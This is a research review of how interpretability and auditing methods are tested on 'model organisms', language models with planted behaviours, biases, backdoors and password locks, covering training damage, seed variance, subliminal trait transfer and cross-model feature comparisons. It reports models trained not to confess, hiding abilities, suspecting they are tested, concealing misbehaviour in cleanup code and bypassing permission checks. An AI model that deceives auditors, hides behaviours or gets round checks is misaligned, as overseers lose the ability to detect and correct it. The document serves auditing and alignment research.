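Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports similar damage in other collections, including AuditBench. Most of the altered models still did well on MMLU, but they followed instructions less reliably and their preferences between outcomes became less consistent. Some also repeated their training data. Of 18,584 texts written by Qwen versions of AuditBench's document-trained models, 15.2% mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the synthetic documents. In a sample of these, 41% of the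 mentions were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as an established fact.

Readers of the post disputed some of this evidence. One, who appears to have worked on AuditBench, replied that its main results used Llama and that its Qwen models had been trained without written reasoning, which probably explains why their reasoning broke down. Another pointed out that we should expect a model trained to flatter or to write poetically to follow precise instructions less well.

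The repetition of training data is harder to explain away. Another team replied that it had found similar leakage in many public model organisms. The team generates many texts with the altered model and ranks them by how much more probable they are under that model than under a trusted reference model. An auditing agent given the top-ranked texts reportedly succeeded on 73% of AuditBench. A deceptive model that had never been trained on documents about its own deception would have no such documents to repeat.

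### Does damage explain the differences?

To test whether damage affects interpretability, Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of *Pando*'s yes-or-no models with DPO. Each retrained model applies the same decision rule as its original and does so correctly at least 95% of the time. The originals scored about 14% lower than the base model on MT-Bench, while the retrained models scored about 6% lower. A judge recognised about 77% of the originals' written solutions, but was right only 53% to 58% of the time with the retrained models.

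Wang and colleagues then asked whether tools worked better on the models that had improved most. Of nine tools and baselines, only the logit lens showed a clear and stable connection. Changes in the four measures of damage and naturalness accounted for an additional 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens's accuracy changed, but none of the four was reliable on its own.

One pair of models shows what could have changed. The planted rule was to reject most BMWs and accept most Toyotas. In the cases where the original model rejected a BMW, the logit lens ranked the brand 23rd on average in the original model and 8th in the retrained one. An agent that read the logit lens's lists mentioned the brand in one of five attempts with the original model and four of five with the retrained one, and its accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.76.

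The comparison within pairs was essential. Among the original 80 models, those that knew more and chatted better were easier to audit with almost every tool. But they were also easier to audit for an agent that saw only ten questions and answers and had no other contact with the model, so the model's knowledge could not have helped that agent.

The connection came from the rules themselves. Some decision trees with several branches depend on only a single fact, because both branches at a split lead to the same answer. Such a rule is easy to guess and does less damage when a model learns it. When Wang and colleagues accounted for each rule's real difficulty, the connection disappeared. Retraining avoids this problem because the old and new models have the same rule.

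They also applied their checks to 19 OLMo models from Szablewski and colleagues. Models that had kept more of their knowledge had higher logit lens scores, with a rank correlation of 0.76 for MMLU, 0.61 for chat quality and 0.58 for natural reasoning. They first subtracted each group's average so that differences between the three behaviours would not produce these correlations.

This result holds only when the logit lens is applied to the altered model on its own. When the lens is applied to the difference from a reference model, the correlation with MMLU is 0.16, and activation oracles show no significant connection either way. The 0.76 estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.92 across 19 models.

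The type of training also explains most of the link between knowledge and readability. A randomly chosen DPO model had a higher logit lens score than a randomly chosen supervised one 96% of the time, and a higher MMLU score 90% of the time. The two may therefore rise together only because DPO improves both. The retrained *Pando* models don't rule this out, since all of them changed from supervised fine-tuning to DPO.

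The readings are also tiny. For the submarine models, relevant words had a total probability of between 0.016% and 0.087%, and Szablewski and colleagues found that readings of single models at the middle layer were no higher than their noise floor. The most common "relevant" word was "/sub", which also occurs in the code of web pages. A reading of the original OLMo model would show how many of these words appeared before the submarine behaviour was planted.

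### Planted biases in medical decisions

The 19 models differ in training recipe as well as damage, so Wang and colleagues built a larger collection in which many models share a recipe. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three biases when answering medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. Each training set had 1,500 cases with patients from the affected group and 500 with patients from other groups, for whom the model should answer normally.

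A model passed only if it showed the bias often enough with the trigger and rarely enough without it. For the racial bias, for example, it had to choose the biased answer for at least 60% of Asian patients and at most 30% of others. Of 603 versions, 163 passed.

DPO reduced the models' general medical accuracy less than supervised fine-tuning did. The supervised models kept 74% of the base model's accuracy on general medical questions when trained to have the age bias, 89% with the race bias and 79% with the gender bias. The DPO models kept 88%, 99% and 96%, respectively. Wang and colleagues suspected that DPO protected accuracy because it restrains training by comparing each answer with what the starting model would say. But when they added a similar restraint to supervised fine-tuning, the model kept no more of its medical accuracy, so DPO's advantage remains unexplained.

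Mixing in ordinary chat data made the models' reasoning easier to recognise in all six comparisons. The models had copied the chat data's habits, such as bulleted lists, which appeared in 11.1% of the solutions compared with 1.5% for the base model. Wang and colleagues checked the cause with a control that most comparisons of recipes lack. They fine-tuned models on the chat data alone, without any medical bias, and found a similar loss of naturalness.

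They therefore advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason. This doesn't directly contradict Minder and colleagues, who wanted to remove a trace from the activations. The unmixed medical models had almost no such trace, so there was little for mixing to remove.

To reduce the damage further, Wang and colleagues moved the altered model's weights part of the way back towards the base model:

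W = W₀ + q(W₁ − W₀),

where W₀ are the base weights, W₁ the weights after fine-tuning and q a number between 0 and 1. For one model with the age bias, moving back by a fifth (q = 0.8) left the bias as strong as before, while at 0.6 or less it became too weak to pass. On average, the merged models had the best combined scores for all three biases, but their advantage over ordinary DPO models was at most about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

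Merging shrinks the whole weight change by the same factor without changing its direction. A method that uses only the leading directions of a weight change would therefore produce the same result before and after merging, no matter how natural the model had become.

An agent then audited all 163 models. It received ten answers from each model, could ask its own medical questions and did not know which bias to look for. Those ten answers were equally accurate with and without the trigger, so the agent couldn't find the bias just by studying mistakes. It was best at finding race bias and worst at finding age bias. The models mentioned the patient's race as a reason in 79% of their biased decisions, gender in 44% and age in 9%, so the agent owed much of its success to reading what the models wrote.

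Tools that use activations helped with race, but steering towards honesty lowered the scores for age. In one case, a steered model made up a lithium prescription, and the agent followed that false lead for the entire attempt and never varied the patient's age.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their checks predict how visible a bias is, but the direction of the effect changed with the bias. Among models with the race bias, those that kept more medical accuracy showed more relevant words in the Jacobian lens (correlation 0.49). For the gender and age biases, models with better chat quality showed fewer relevant words (−0.40 and −0.49). These results therefore don't show whether a new bias would be easier or harder to see in a less damaged model.

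### Which control removes which cause

A difference in scores between two recipes can have at least four causes other than the interpretability method.

| Cause | Control | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the behaviour | Match behaviour rates, and check unrelated prompts | Amount of training and learning rate |
| Damage to the model | Plant the same behaviour again with less damage | The type of training used to reduce the damage |
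| Style of the data | Train a control model on data in the same style without the behaviour | Any other difference between the two datasets |
| Choice of base model | Repeat all the recipes on a second base model | How well each recipe suits each model |

Szablewski and colleagues controlled the first and fourth causes, and Wang and colleagues mainly controlled the second. Neither study trained a harmless control for every recipe. Their results show that the recipe changes how readable a model is, but not how much of any single score comes from the behaviour and how much comes from the way the researchers wrote the training data.

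Changing the base model had mixed effects. With activation oracles and steering, the training recipes for the Italian food behaviour ranked in much the same order in OLMo and Gemma, but those for the cake behaviour mentioned earlier did not. Testing a second base model can therefore show that a ranking is fragile, but agreement between two small models is only modest evidence that the ranking would hold in a third.

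Two findings about realistic models seem to conflict, but both can be true of the same model. Szablewski and colleagues found that models made with integrated training, the most realistic recipe, were among the hardest to read. Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens worked better on models that had stayed closer to their base. Among the five OLMo submarine models, integrated training gave the lowest score when the lens was applied to the difference from the ancestor, and the highest when it was applied to the model alone. The result for the difference deserves more weight, because the scores were well above the noise floor.

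Damage also can't explain most of the spread that Szablewski and colleagues found. Activation oracles did much better on some recipes than on others, but none of Wang and colleagues' measures predicted which ones. The remaining possible explanations include the style of the examples, the learning rate and how many unrelated things the model learned at the same time.

A planted behaviour may not survive some audits. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (2026) that fine-tuning a deceptive model as part of an audit can erase the deception. The model then answers honestly, and the auditor may mistake this for a confession. Matching behaviour rates before the audit doesn't prevent this error, so a researcher would also have to measure the rate afterwards.

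Both studies used small models and planted one simple behaviour at a time. A billion-weight model trained to favour risotto has no incentive to hide that preference, and Szablewski and colleagues doubt that models of this size could support more sophisticated behaviours such as deception. Both studies also changed only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect that a behaviour learned in pretraining might be harder to find, but nobody has tested this with matched rates.

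They also did not vary the strength of a behaviour while keeping its subject the same. The submarine habit was the strongest and often the easiest to read, but words about submarines may also be easier to recognise than words about a wrong oven temperature. Training each behaviour at several rates, with every recipe, would show how much of the difference is due to strength.

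## Differences that come from the training run or from ancestry

Two models trained with the same recipe on the same data can still differ, because the starting weights and the order of the examples can both change what a model learns. Comparing a model that has a planted property with one that doesn't therefore also means comparing two training runs. The models can also be too similar, because a control model can pick up the planted property from the model it is supposed to differ from.

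### Different weights, same function

Some of the difference between two runs has no effect on what the networks do. Suppose one unit in a layer responds to stripes and another to circles. If the two units swap places, and the weights that read from them swap accordingly, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write this as

W′ = PW, b′ = Pb, V′ = VPᵀ,

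where W and b are the weights and constants of a layer, V the weights of the next layer, and P a matrix that reorders the units. Pᵀ reverses the reordering, so the next layer receives what it did before. A network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such orders, compared with roughly 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. The random seed determines which order a training run ends up with.

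For this reason, researchers can't simply subtract one independently trained network from another, and some backdoor detectors sort the weights before comparing them. Ainsworth and colleagues instead tried to reorder one network to match the other. One of their methods runs both networks on the same inputs and looks for the reordering that brings the second network's activations closest to the first's. After reordering, a blend of the weights of two image classifiers trained from different seeds did about as well as the originals. On ImageNet, a much larger task, the blends still did worse than the originals.

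Networks that differ only in the order of their units always give the same answers, so two runs that give different answers must also differ in some other way.

### How much two runs can differ

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same BERT model 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. McCoy and colleagues also tested them on pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

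The worst models had apparently learned that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This works well enough on the training data that nothing in training rules it out. The usual name for this problem, underspecification, comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on these 100 models, which found that those relying on shared words and those relying on grammar were in separate regions of weight space. An interpretability method could therefore correctly give different explanations for two models with the same training data, and a researcher who expected the same explanation for both would mistake this for unreliability.

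Models trained entirely from scratch also vary. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and orders of examples. They used each copy to build a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how closely the system's gender bias for 60 occupations followed the real shares of men and women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the copy, although the systems' accuracy hardly varied.

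van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for the Pythia language models, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except for two of the largest models, whose training had become unstable. Individual answers varied more. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀),

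where p is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer and p₀ the share expected by chance. At the end of training it was about 0.5. With four equally popular options, this would mean that two models chose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Yet probes for properties such as parts of speech scored much the same whatever the seed, so two models can contain the same information and still often disagree.

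Individual units and features are less consistent. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had a counterpart in the other models that was active on the same inputs. Features also depend on the interpretability tool's own random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to the same Llama 3 8B activations from different seeds and found that only 30% of the features matched. This is why researchers usually compare two models with a single dictionary.

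The mismatch matters less than you might expect from the 30% figure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappear from seed to seed carry most of the useful information. The others have little effect individually, and many are different ways of dividing up the same small part of the activations. Still, anyone who finds a feature in only one of two models should check that it reappears with another seed before concluding much from it.

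### How many runs a comparison needs

Sellam and colleagues used their 25 copies of BERT to test a treatment for gender bias. They trained each copy further on text with male and female pronouns randomly swapped, and the average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261. That drop of 0.162 is small compared with the gap of about 0.6 between the most and least biased untreated copies. If they had compared one treated copy with one untreated copy from another seed, the treatment could easily have seemed to increase the bias.

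Each treated copy started as one of the untreated ones, so the study could compare it with its own earlier state. To estimate the uncertainty, the study resampled seeds and occupations with replacement 1,000 times, recalculating the average difference each time. The drop was statistically significant (p = 0.001).

They also trained 25 new copies from scratch on the swapped text. The average correlation was 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the treated copies, but the difference was not significant in an unpaired comparison (p = 0.132). If they had resampled only the seeds and kept the 60 occupations fixed, p would have been 0.005, and the result would have looked much more certain than it was. Experiments with planted behaviours have the same two sources of chance, the training runs and the test prompts.

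A common rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 (1 − ρ) (σ/δ)².

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, δ is the difference the researcher wants to detect, and ρ is the correlation between the two models in a pair, which is 0 if they are unrelated. With this many runs, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

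The number of training runs needed to detect a difference depends heavily on the model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. To detect a one-point difference between unrelated groups, a researcher would need about 10 runs per group with the smaller model and about 80 with the larger. If the models were paired and their error rates had a correlation of 0.75 within pairs, 20 pairs of the larger model would be enough.

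A single pair of models gives no estimate of σ, so the researcher can't separate the effect of the property from that of the seed. Training a few more control models from different seeds would at least show how large a difference to expect by chance.

Starting both models from the same base usually makes them more alike, because they inherit the same peculiarities from pretraining. But McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 models from one BERT, and the models' scores on one test still ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A shared base also limits the conclusion, since the result may depend on that base's peculiarities.

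Researchers should also check that models match their labels. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examined three PolyPythias models that supposedly had the original Pythia's order of examples but different starting weights. After the first training step, their weights were identical to the original's, apparently because of an accidental reset. Anyone who used these models to study the effect of starting weights was comparing models that had started from the same weights.

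### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A shared base has another cost. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pass on a preference through data that seem to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
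2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student 50 questions such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

A student based on Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers after fine-tuning on numbers written by a teacher that loved wolves, compared with 8.9% before. Those numbers look harmless to a reader. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced most of the effect to a few positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens.

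Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation. In a simplified form, let the teacher and student both start from the weights θ₀, and let the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on any set of inputs change by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. Then

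Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0,

so if the teacher's outputs have changed at all, the student's step goes partly in the same direction as the teacher's change, even when the inputs are just numbers. This holds for one small step on the teacher's full outputs, whereas real students take many steps on sampled text. It also depends on the shared start. In a student with other starting weights, the same change Δ would affect different units and need not have anything to do with wolves.

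Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the change in the activations. The instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction, and the student learned to shift its own in a similar direction. When they replaced this part of the student's activations with the original model's, the student lost more than half of its preference for the animal.

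The obvious control is a student with a different base model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer in that case. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar test with an ability instead of a preference. A Qwen model was trained to count letters. Another copy of Qwen gained some of this ability when trained on the first model's answers to unrelated requests. A student based on Nemotron reached 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on answers from an ordinary Qwen.

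Tang and colleagues tested the role of the base model more systematically, using thousands of students. They measured the probability each student assigned to the teacher's favourite animal after phrases like "My favorite animal is the". The controls were students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
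|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row has more successful students than chance would produce, so a shared base is not strictly necessary, though it makes the effect much stronger. The medians leave out students that failed to beat the controls, so the typical gain across all students was even smaller. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often took so much training that it damaged the students' general use of language.

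In a second set of experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as companies often do when they train a small model to imitate a large one. Preferences then also passed between models with different bases, and transfer was not consistently stronger between models with the same base. This is partly because the probabilities include those for the animal's name. A different base therefore blocks most of the effect when the student learns from lists of numbers, but not when it learns from probabilities. It also can't be relied on to block the effect with ordinary text. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose.

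### A control that isn't clean

Suppose a researcher plants a preference for Italian food in one model, then has that model write training texts for the control that are meant to be neutral. The control may pick up some of the preference even if the researcher deletes every text that mentions food. The difference between the two models would then shrink, and correctly detecting the preference in the control would look like a false positive.

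Measuring the control's behaviour rate may not reveal the problem. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using an instruction at the start of each conversation to tell the student it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 0.9% when they told it that it was Qwen.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is in practice. Most experiments use LoRA, and Nief and colleagues found that the preference no longer passed to the student when they trained all the weights instead. They concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer under full fine-tuning when the teacher gets its preference from steering, and Tang and colleagues produced the effect with a different training algorithm. Avoiding LoRA is therefore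 not a reliable safeguard. It is safer to have the unaltered base model write the control's data, as Tang and colleagues did.

### Models from different makers

An auditor who wants to know what is unusual about a new model may have to compare it with one from another company. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried this with their crosscoder, which reserves some features for each model. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, after matching up the points where the two models had processed the same words.

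The researchers found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, along with narrower ones about Taiwan and Hong Kong. The DeepSeek model had a similar feature for agreement with the party. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which the researchers had not been looking for.

They checked the features by steering. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. When they turned the party feature down, Qwen gave a more truthful answer, and when they turned it up, Qwen produced propaganda. Turning up the Llama feature led to claims of American superiority, but turning it down had no clear effect. When they turned the copyright feature down, GPT-OSS-20B tried to write song lyrics but mostly made them up. When they turned it up, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe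 for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

These tests show that the features affect behaviour. To find out whether they were exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They translated each feature with this map, steered both models, and had a language model rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is

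6 − similarity,

and the main features all scored 5. However, a high score could also mean that the map translated the feature badly. Jiralerspong and Bricken are careful about the wording, too. Llama may well know the party's positions. They claim only that it has no matching direction that controls its answers in the same way.

The party feature appeared in all five crosscoders trained on the same copies of Llama and Qwen, and the American feature appeared in four. The crosscoders differed in their seed or in how many features they reserved for each model. The result is good evidence that the tool reliably finds the party feature in this version of Qwen, but it can't show whether Qwen would have the feature if Alibaba trained it again from another seed.

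Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that the method also can't determine where the features came from. The developers may have trained for the behaviour on purpose, or the model may have picked it up from its data. Llama and Qwen differ in their data, design, starting weights and later training, and there is no version of Qwen that lacks only the suspected cause.

Ancestry also complicates what Jiralerspong and Bricken describe as a replication in the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek made that model by further training Qwen's 8B base model, so it may have inherited the feature. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than a similar feature in an unrelated Chinese model would be.

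Comparing Qwen3 8B with its own base model would be a useful next step. If steering with the same feature changed the base model's text in the same way, the later training probably did not create the feature. Tracing it to particular documents would require retraining the model without them, from several seeds.

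## Whether results carry over to behaviours nobody planted

Nobody had planted the party feature in Qwen as a test, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had no known answer to check their results against. Developers mostly worry about faults like this, which arise in ordinary training. But most of the evidence about whether interpretability methods can find such faults comes from faults that researchers planted.

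### The case for planted behaviours

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) argue that developers first need to try their tests on models they have deliberately made deceptive. A model that deceives its developers well also passes their tests, so they can't use it to learn whether the tests work. Hubinger and colleagues expected deliberately deceptive models to be a great testbed for interpretability.

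They also ranked model organisms by realism. Models that someone trained or instructed to misbehave rank lowest, because they show only that the behaviour is possible. Models that start to misbehave in a training setup chosen to encourage it rank higher, followed by those that do so in normal training, and then those that do so in spite of training against it. The Italian-food model and the AuditBench models are in the lowest rank. A reader of the proposal objected that experiments with any such "spoonfeeding" aren't very informative about what a model would do by itself. This is a good objection to using planted deception to estimate how likely real deception is, but it matters less for testing a detector, provided planted and natural deception look alike inside the model.

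Sheshadri and colleagues write that methods from Anthropic's auditing game, where the behaviours were planted, informed its later audits of production models. This shows that the methods were useful enough to keep, but not that their findings were correct. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe how Anthropic used interpretability tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's questions included whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so, or was thinking about how a grader would score it. One recent system card concluded that a model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehaviour. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of these case studies don't compare the tool with reading the transcript, so it's hard to tell how much the tool added.

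Some audits traced a behaviour nobody had planted to the model's training data. According to *Where do LLM values come from*, Anthropic found in 2025 that certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. In another case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. A natural language autoencoder pointed to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

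Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the cause could be guessed without the autoencoder. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each for five possible causes, ten times. The published cause was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.1 and in six of ten by Claude Opus 4.5. In three other published cases, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least eight times out of ten. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models. An auditor with three good guesses still has to find out which one is right.

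Image classifiers provide a clearer success, since trigger inversion found natural trojans as well as planted ones.

### The case against

Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, give several reasons why results from narrow fine-tuning might not carry over. One is that the planted subject is prominent in the activations. Another is that the model behaves oddly in other contexts, in ways that a broader mixture of data would correct. They also suspect that what the model learns this way is fragile and disappears when the context changes slightly.

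Slocum planted false facts in models to create a test for auditors. The models brought up these facts in mostly unrelated conversations, which made the test too easy. Colleagues then looked for the facts in the models' activations, which led to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

Arcadia Alignment compares direct training on a behaviour to forcing someone to profess a religion. That person probably differs in many ways from someone who chose to believe. Arcadia's researchers therefore want to try changing a model's motives and letting the behaviour follow.

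If planted behaviours are easier to find than unplanted ones, failing to find them is stronger evidence against a method than finding them is in its favour. But they aren't always easier to find. AuditBench trained its models not to confess, and Szablewski and colleagues found that integrated training made behaviours hard to read.

Cloud and Slocum also give some counterarguments. A well-understood effect can be extrapolated, as with subliminal learning, where theory suggests when it should occur. Some companies' customers fine-tune models on narrow data and then use them, so narrow fine-tuning is realistic for those models. A scheming model might also have its schemes in mind during unrelated conversations, which would make the prominence of a planted behaviour realistic too, but nobody has a naturally scheming model to check this on.

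One reader replied that all training after pretraining is narrow and that frontier models show the same oddities. Another answered that researchers' fine-tuning is narrower still. A third had studied password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. In a toy experiment, locks added by fine-tuning were more fragile than locks learned from scratch. The reader guessed that unlocking a model takes 2 to 10 times as many examples as the study had estimated, but not 100 times as many. If so, the experiments' overall findings are still roughly right.

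### Testing tools on ordinary mistakes

Karvonen and colleagues' program, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in models that nobody has altered to show it. It gives a model 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 answers to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for something odd that happens in at least 30% of them. An agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

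For example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which returns

⌊random × max⌋ + min,

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With the inputs 10 and 2, the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, claiming that the result was between 2 and 9. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower" it appeared in about 57%, and removing the surrounding code made almost no difference. Gemma had evidently relied on what the names suggested.

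Karvonen and colleagues turned each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They kept only clear cases, counting a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. A second model, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The table shows the AUC on 1,294 claims for three predictors.

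| Given to the predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and for all 4,433 claims about Gemma before the researchers filtered out vague, confounded or unreproducible ones. Allowing more tool calls didn't help either.

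The predictors did take the interpretability tools into account. In one conversation, the user hadn't named a Twitch channel, but Gemma looked up "xqc", a default value it had copied from the description of a different tool. The natural language autoencoder described the activations as about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Overall, the autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit wouldn't matter. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% when the edit did matter and rose from 74% to 81% when it didn't.

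Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour is easier to find because it shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as a secret word. The causes of the natural behaviours were in the prompt, which the predictor already had. The predictor lacked the connection between cause and behaviour, which appeared in the natural language autoencoder's output for only 3 of 479 true claims.

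This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of planting, because the task differs too. Auditing games usually involve finding what is strange about a model, while CHIVE involves judging whether a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. The task in *Pando* was similar to CHIVE's but used planted rules, and sparse-autoencoder features didn't help there either. Two attribution methods did help in *Pando*, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test them. A researcher could separate the two explanations by fine-tuning a model to misread functions whose inputs have certain names, then testing the same tools on this planted error and on Gemma's natural one.

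Karvonen and colleagues also cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. Training on natural behaviours carried over better in their own experiments. They trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change the models' own answers, and both models also got better at judging whether a planted hint had influenced them. However, a Llama model trained on the same facts about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well as Qwen3-8B did, so the improvement doesn't show that the models can look inside themselves.

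### What each answer key leaves out

CHIVE gets its answers by running the experiment on the model itself rather than planting a behaviour, which avoids the side effects of planting and any doubt about whether the model learned the behaviour. It also includes edits that made no difference, so it measures false alarms. But anyone who can query the model could run the same experiment, so the test is useful only as a stand-in for harder questions.

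CHIVE also can't show which training data caused Gemma's error or which part of the network produces it. It covers only behaviour common enough to notice. The Italian-food models showed their preference in well under 30% of answers about food, so CHIVE would probably have missed that preference. It would also miss a backdoor unless a prompt happened to contain the trigger. When researchers plant a behaviour, they know what they put into the training data even if the model hardly ever shows the behaviour.

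Neither kind of test directly answers the questions that system cards raise. Suppose a tool suggests that a model regarded bypassing a permission check as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check if it had regarded the bypass as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple mistakes, and that more sophisticated behaviour may be easier to recognise in activations.

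### Retraining without the suspected data

A natural behaviour can also be tested through its training data. If a method blames a set of examples A, researchers can remove them from the data d and retrain. For comparison, they retrain without an equally large random set B. The effect of the suspected examples is

rate(M(d without B)) − rate(M(d without A)),

where "rate" is the behaviour rate. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains why most tests of such methods plant the examples instead, which is that nobody knows the true culprits in real data. Retraining also requires the original data and recipe. Ai2, which develops OLMo, publishes both, along with models from intermediate stages of training.

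Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies this test to OLMo 2 7B. Before DPO, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Nobody had planned this. Goodfire averaged the difference between the activations for the new, compliant answers and those for the old refusals, which gave a vector v. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, it also calculated

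u = h(preferred) − h(rejected),

where h is the average activation over an answer, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of u and v. In the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused.

Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than removing pairs chosen by a language model or by a gradient-based method. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, but this also trains the model to refuse, so it's a less direct test of what the original pairs did. Removing all answers written by four of the 20 models that produced the data reduced harmful answers by 84%.

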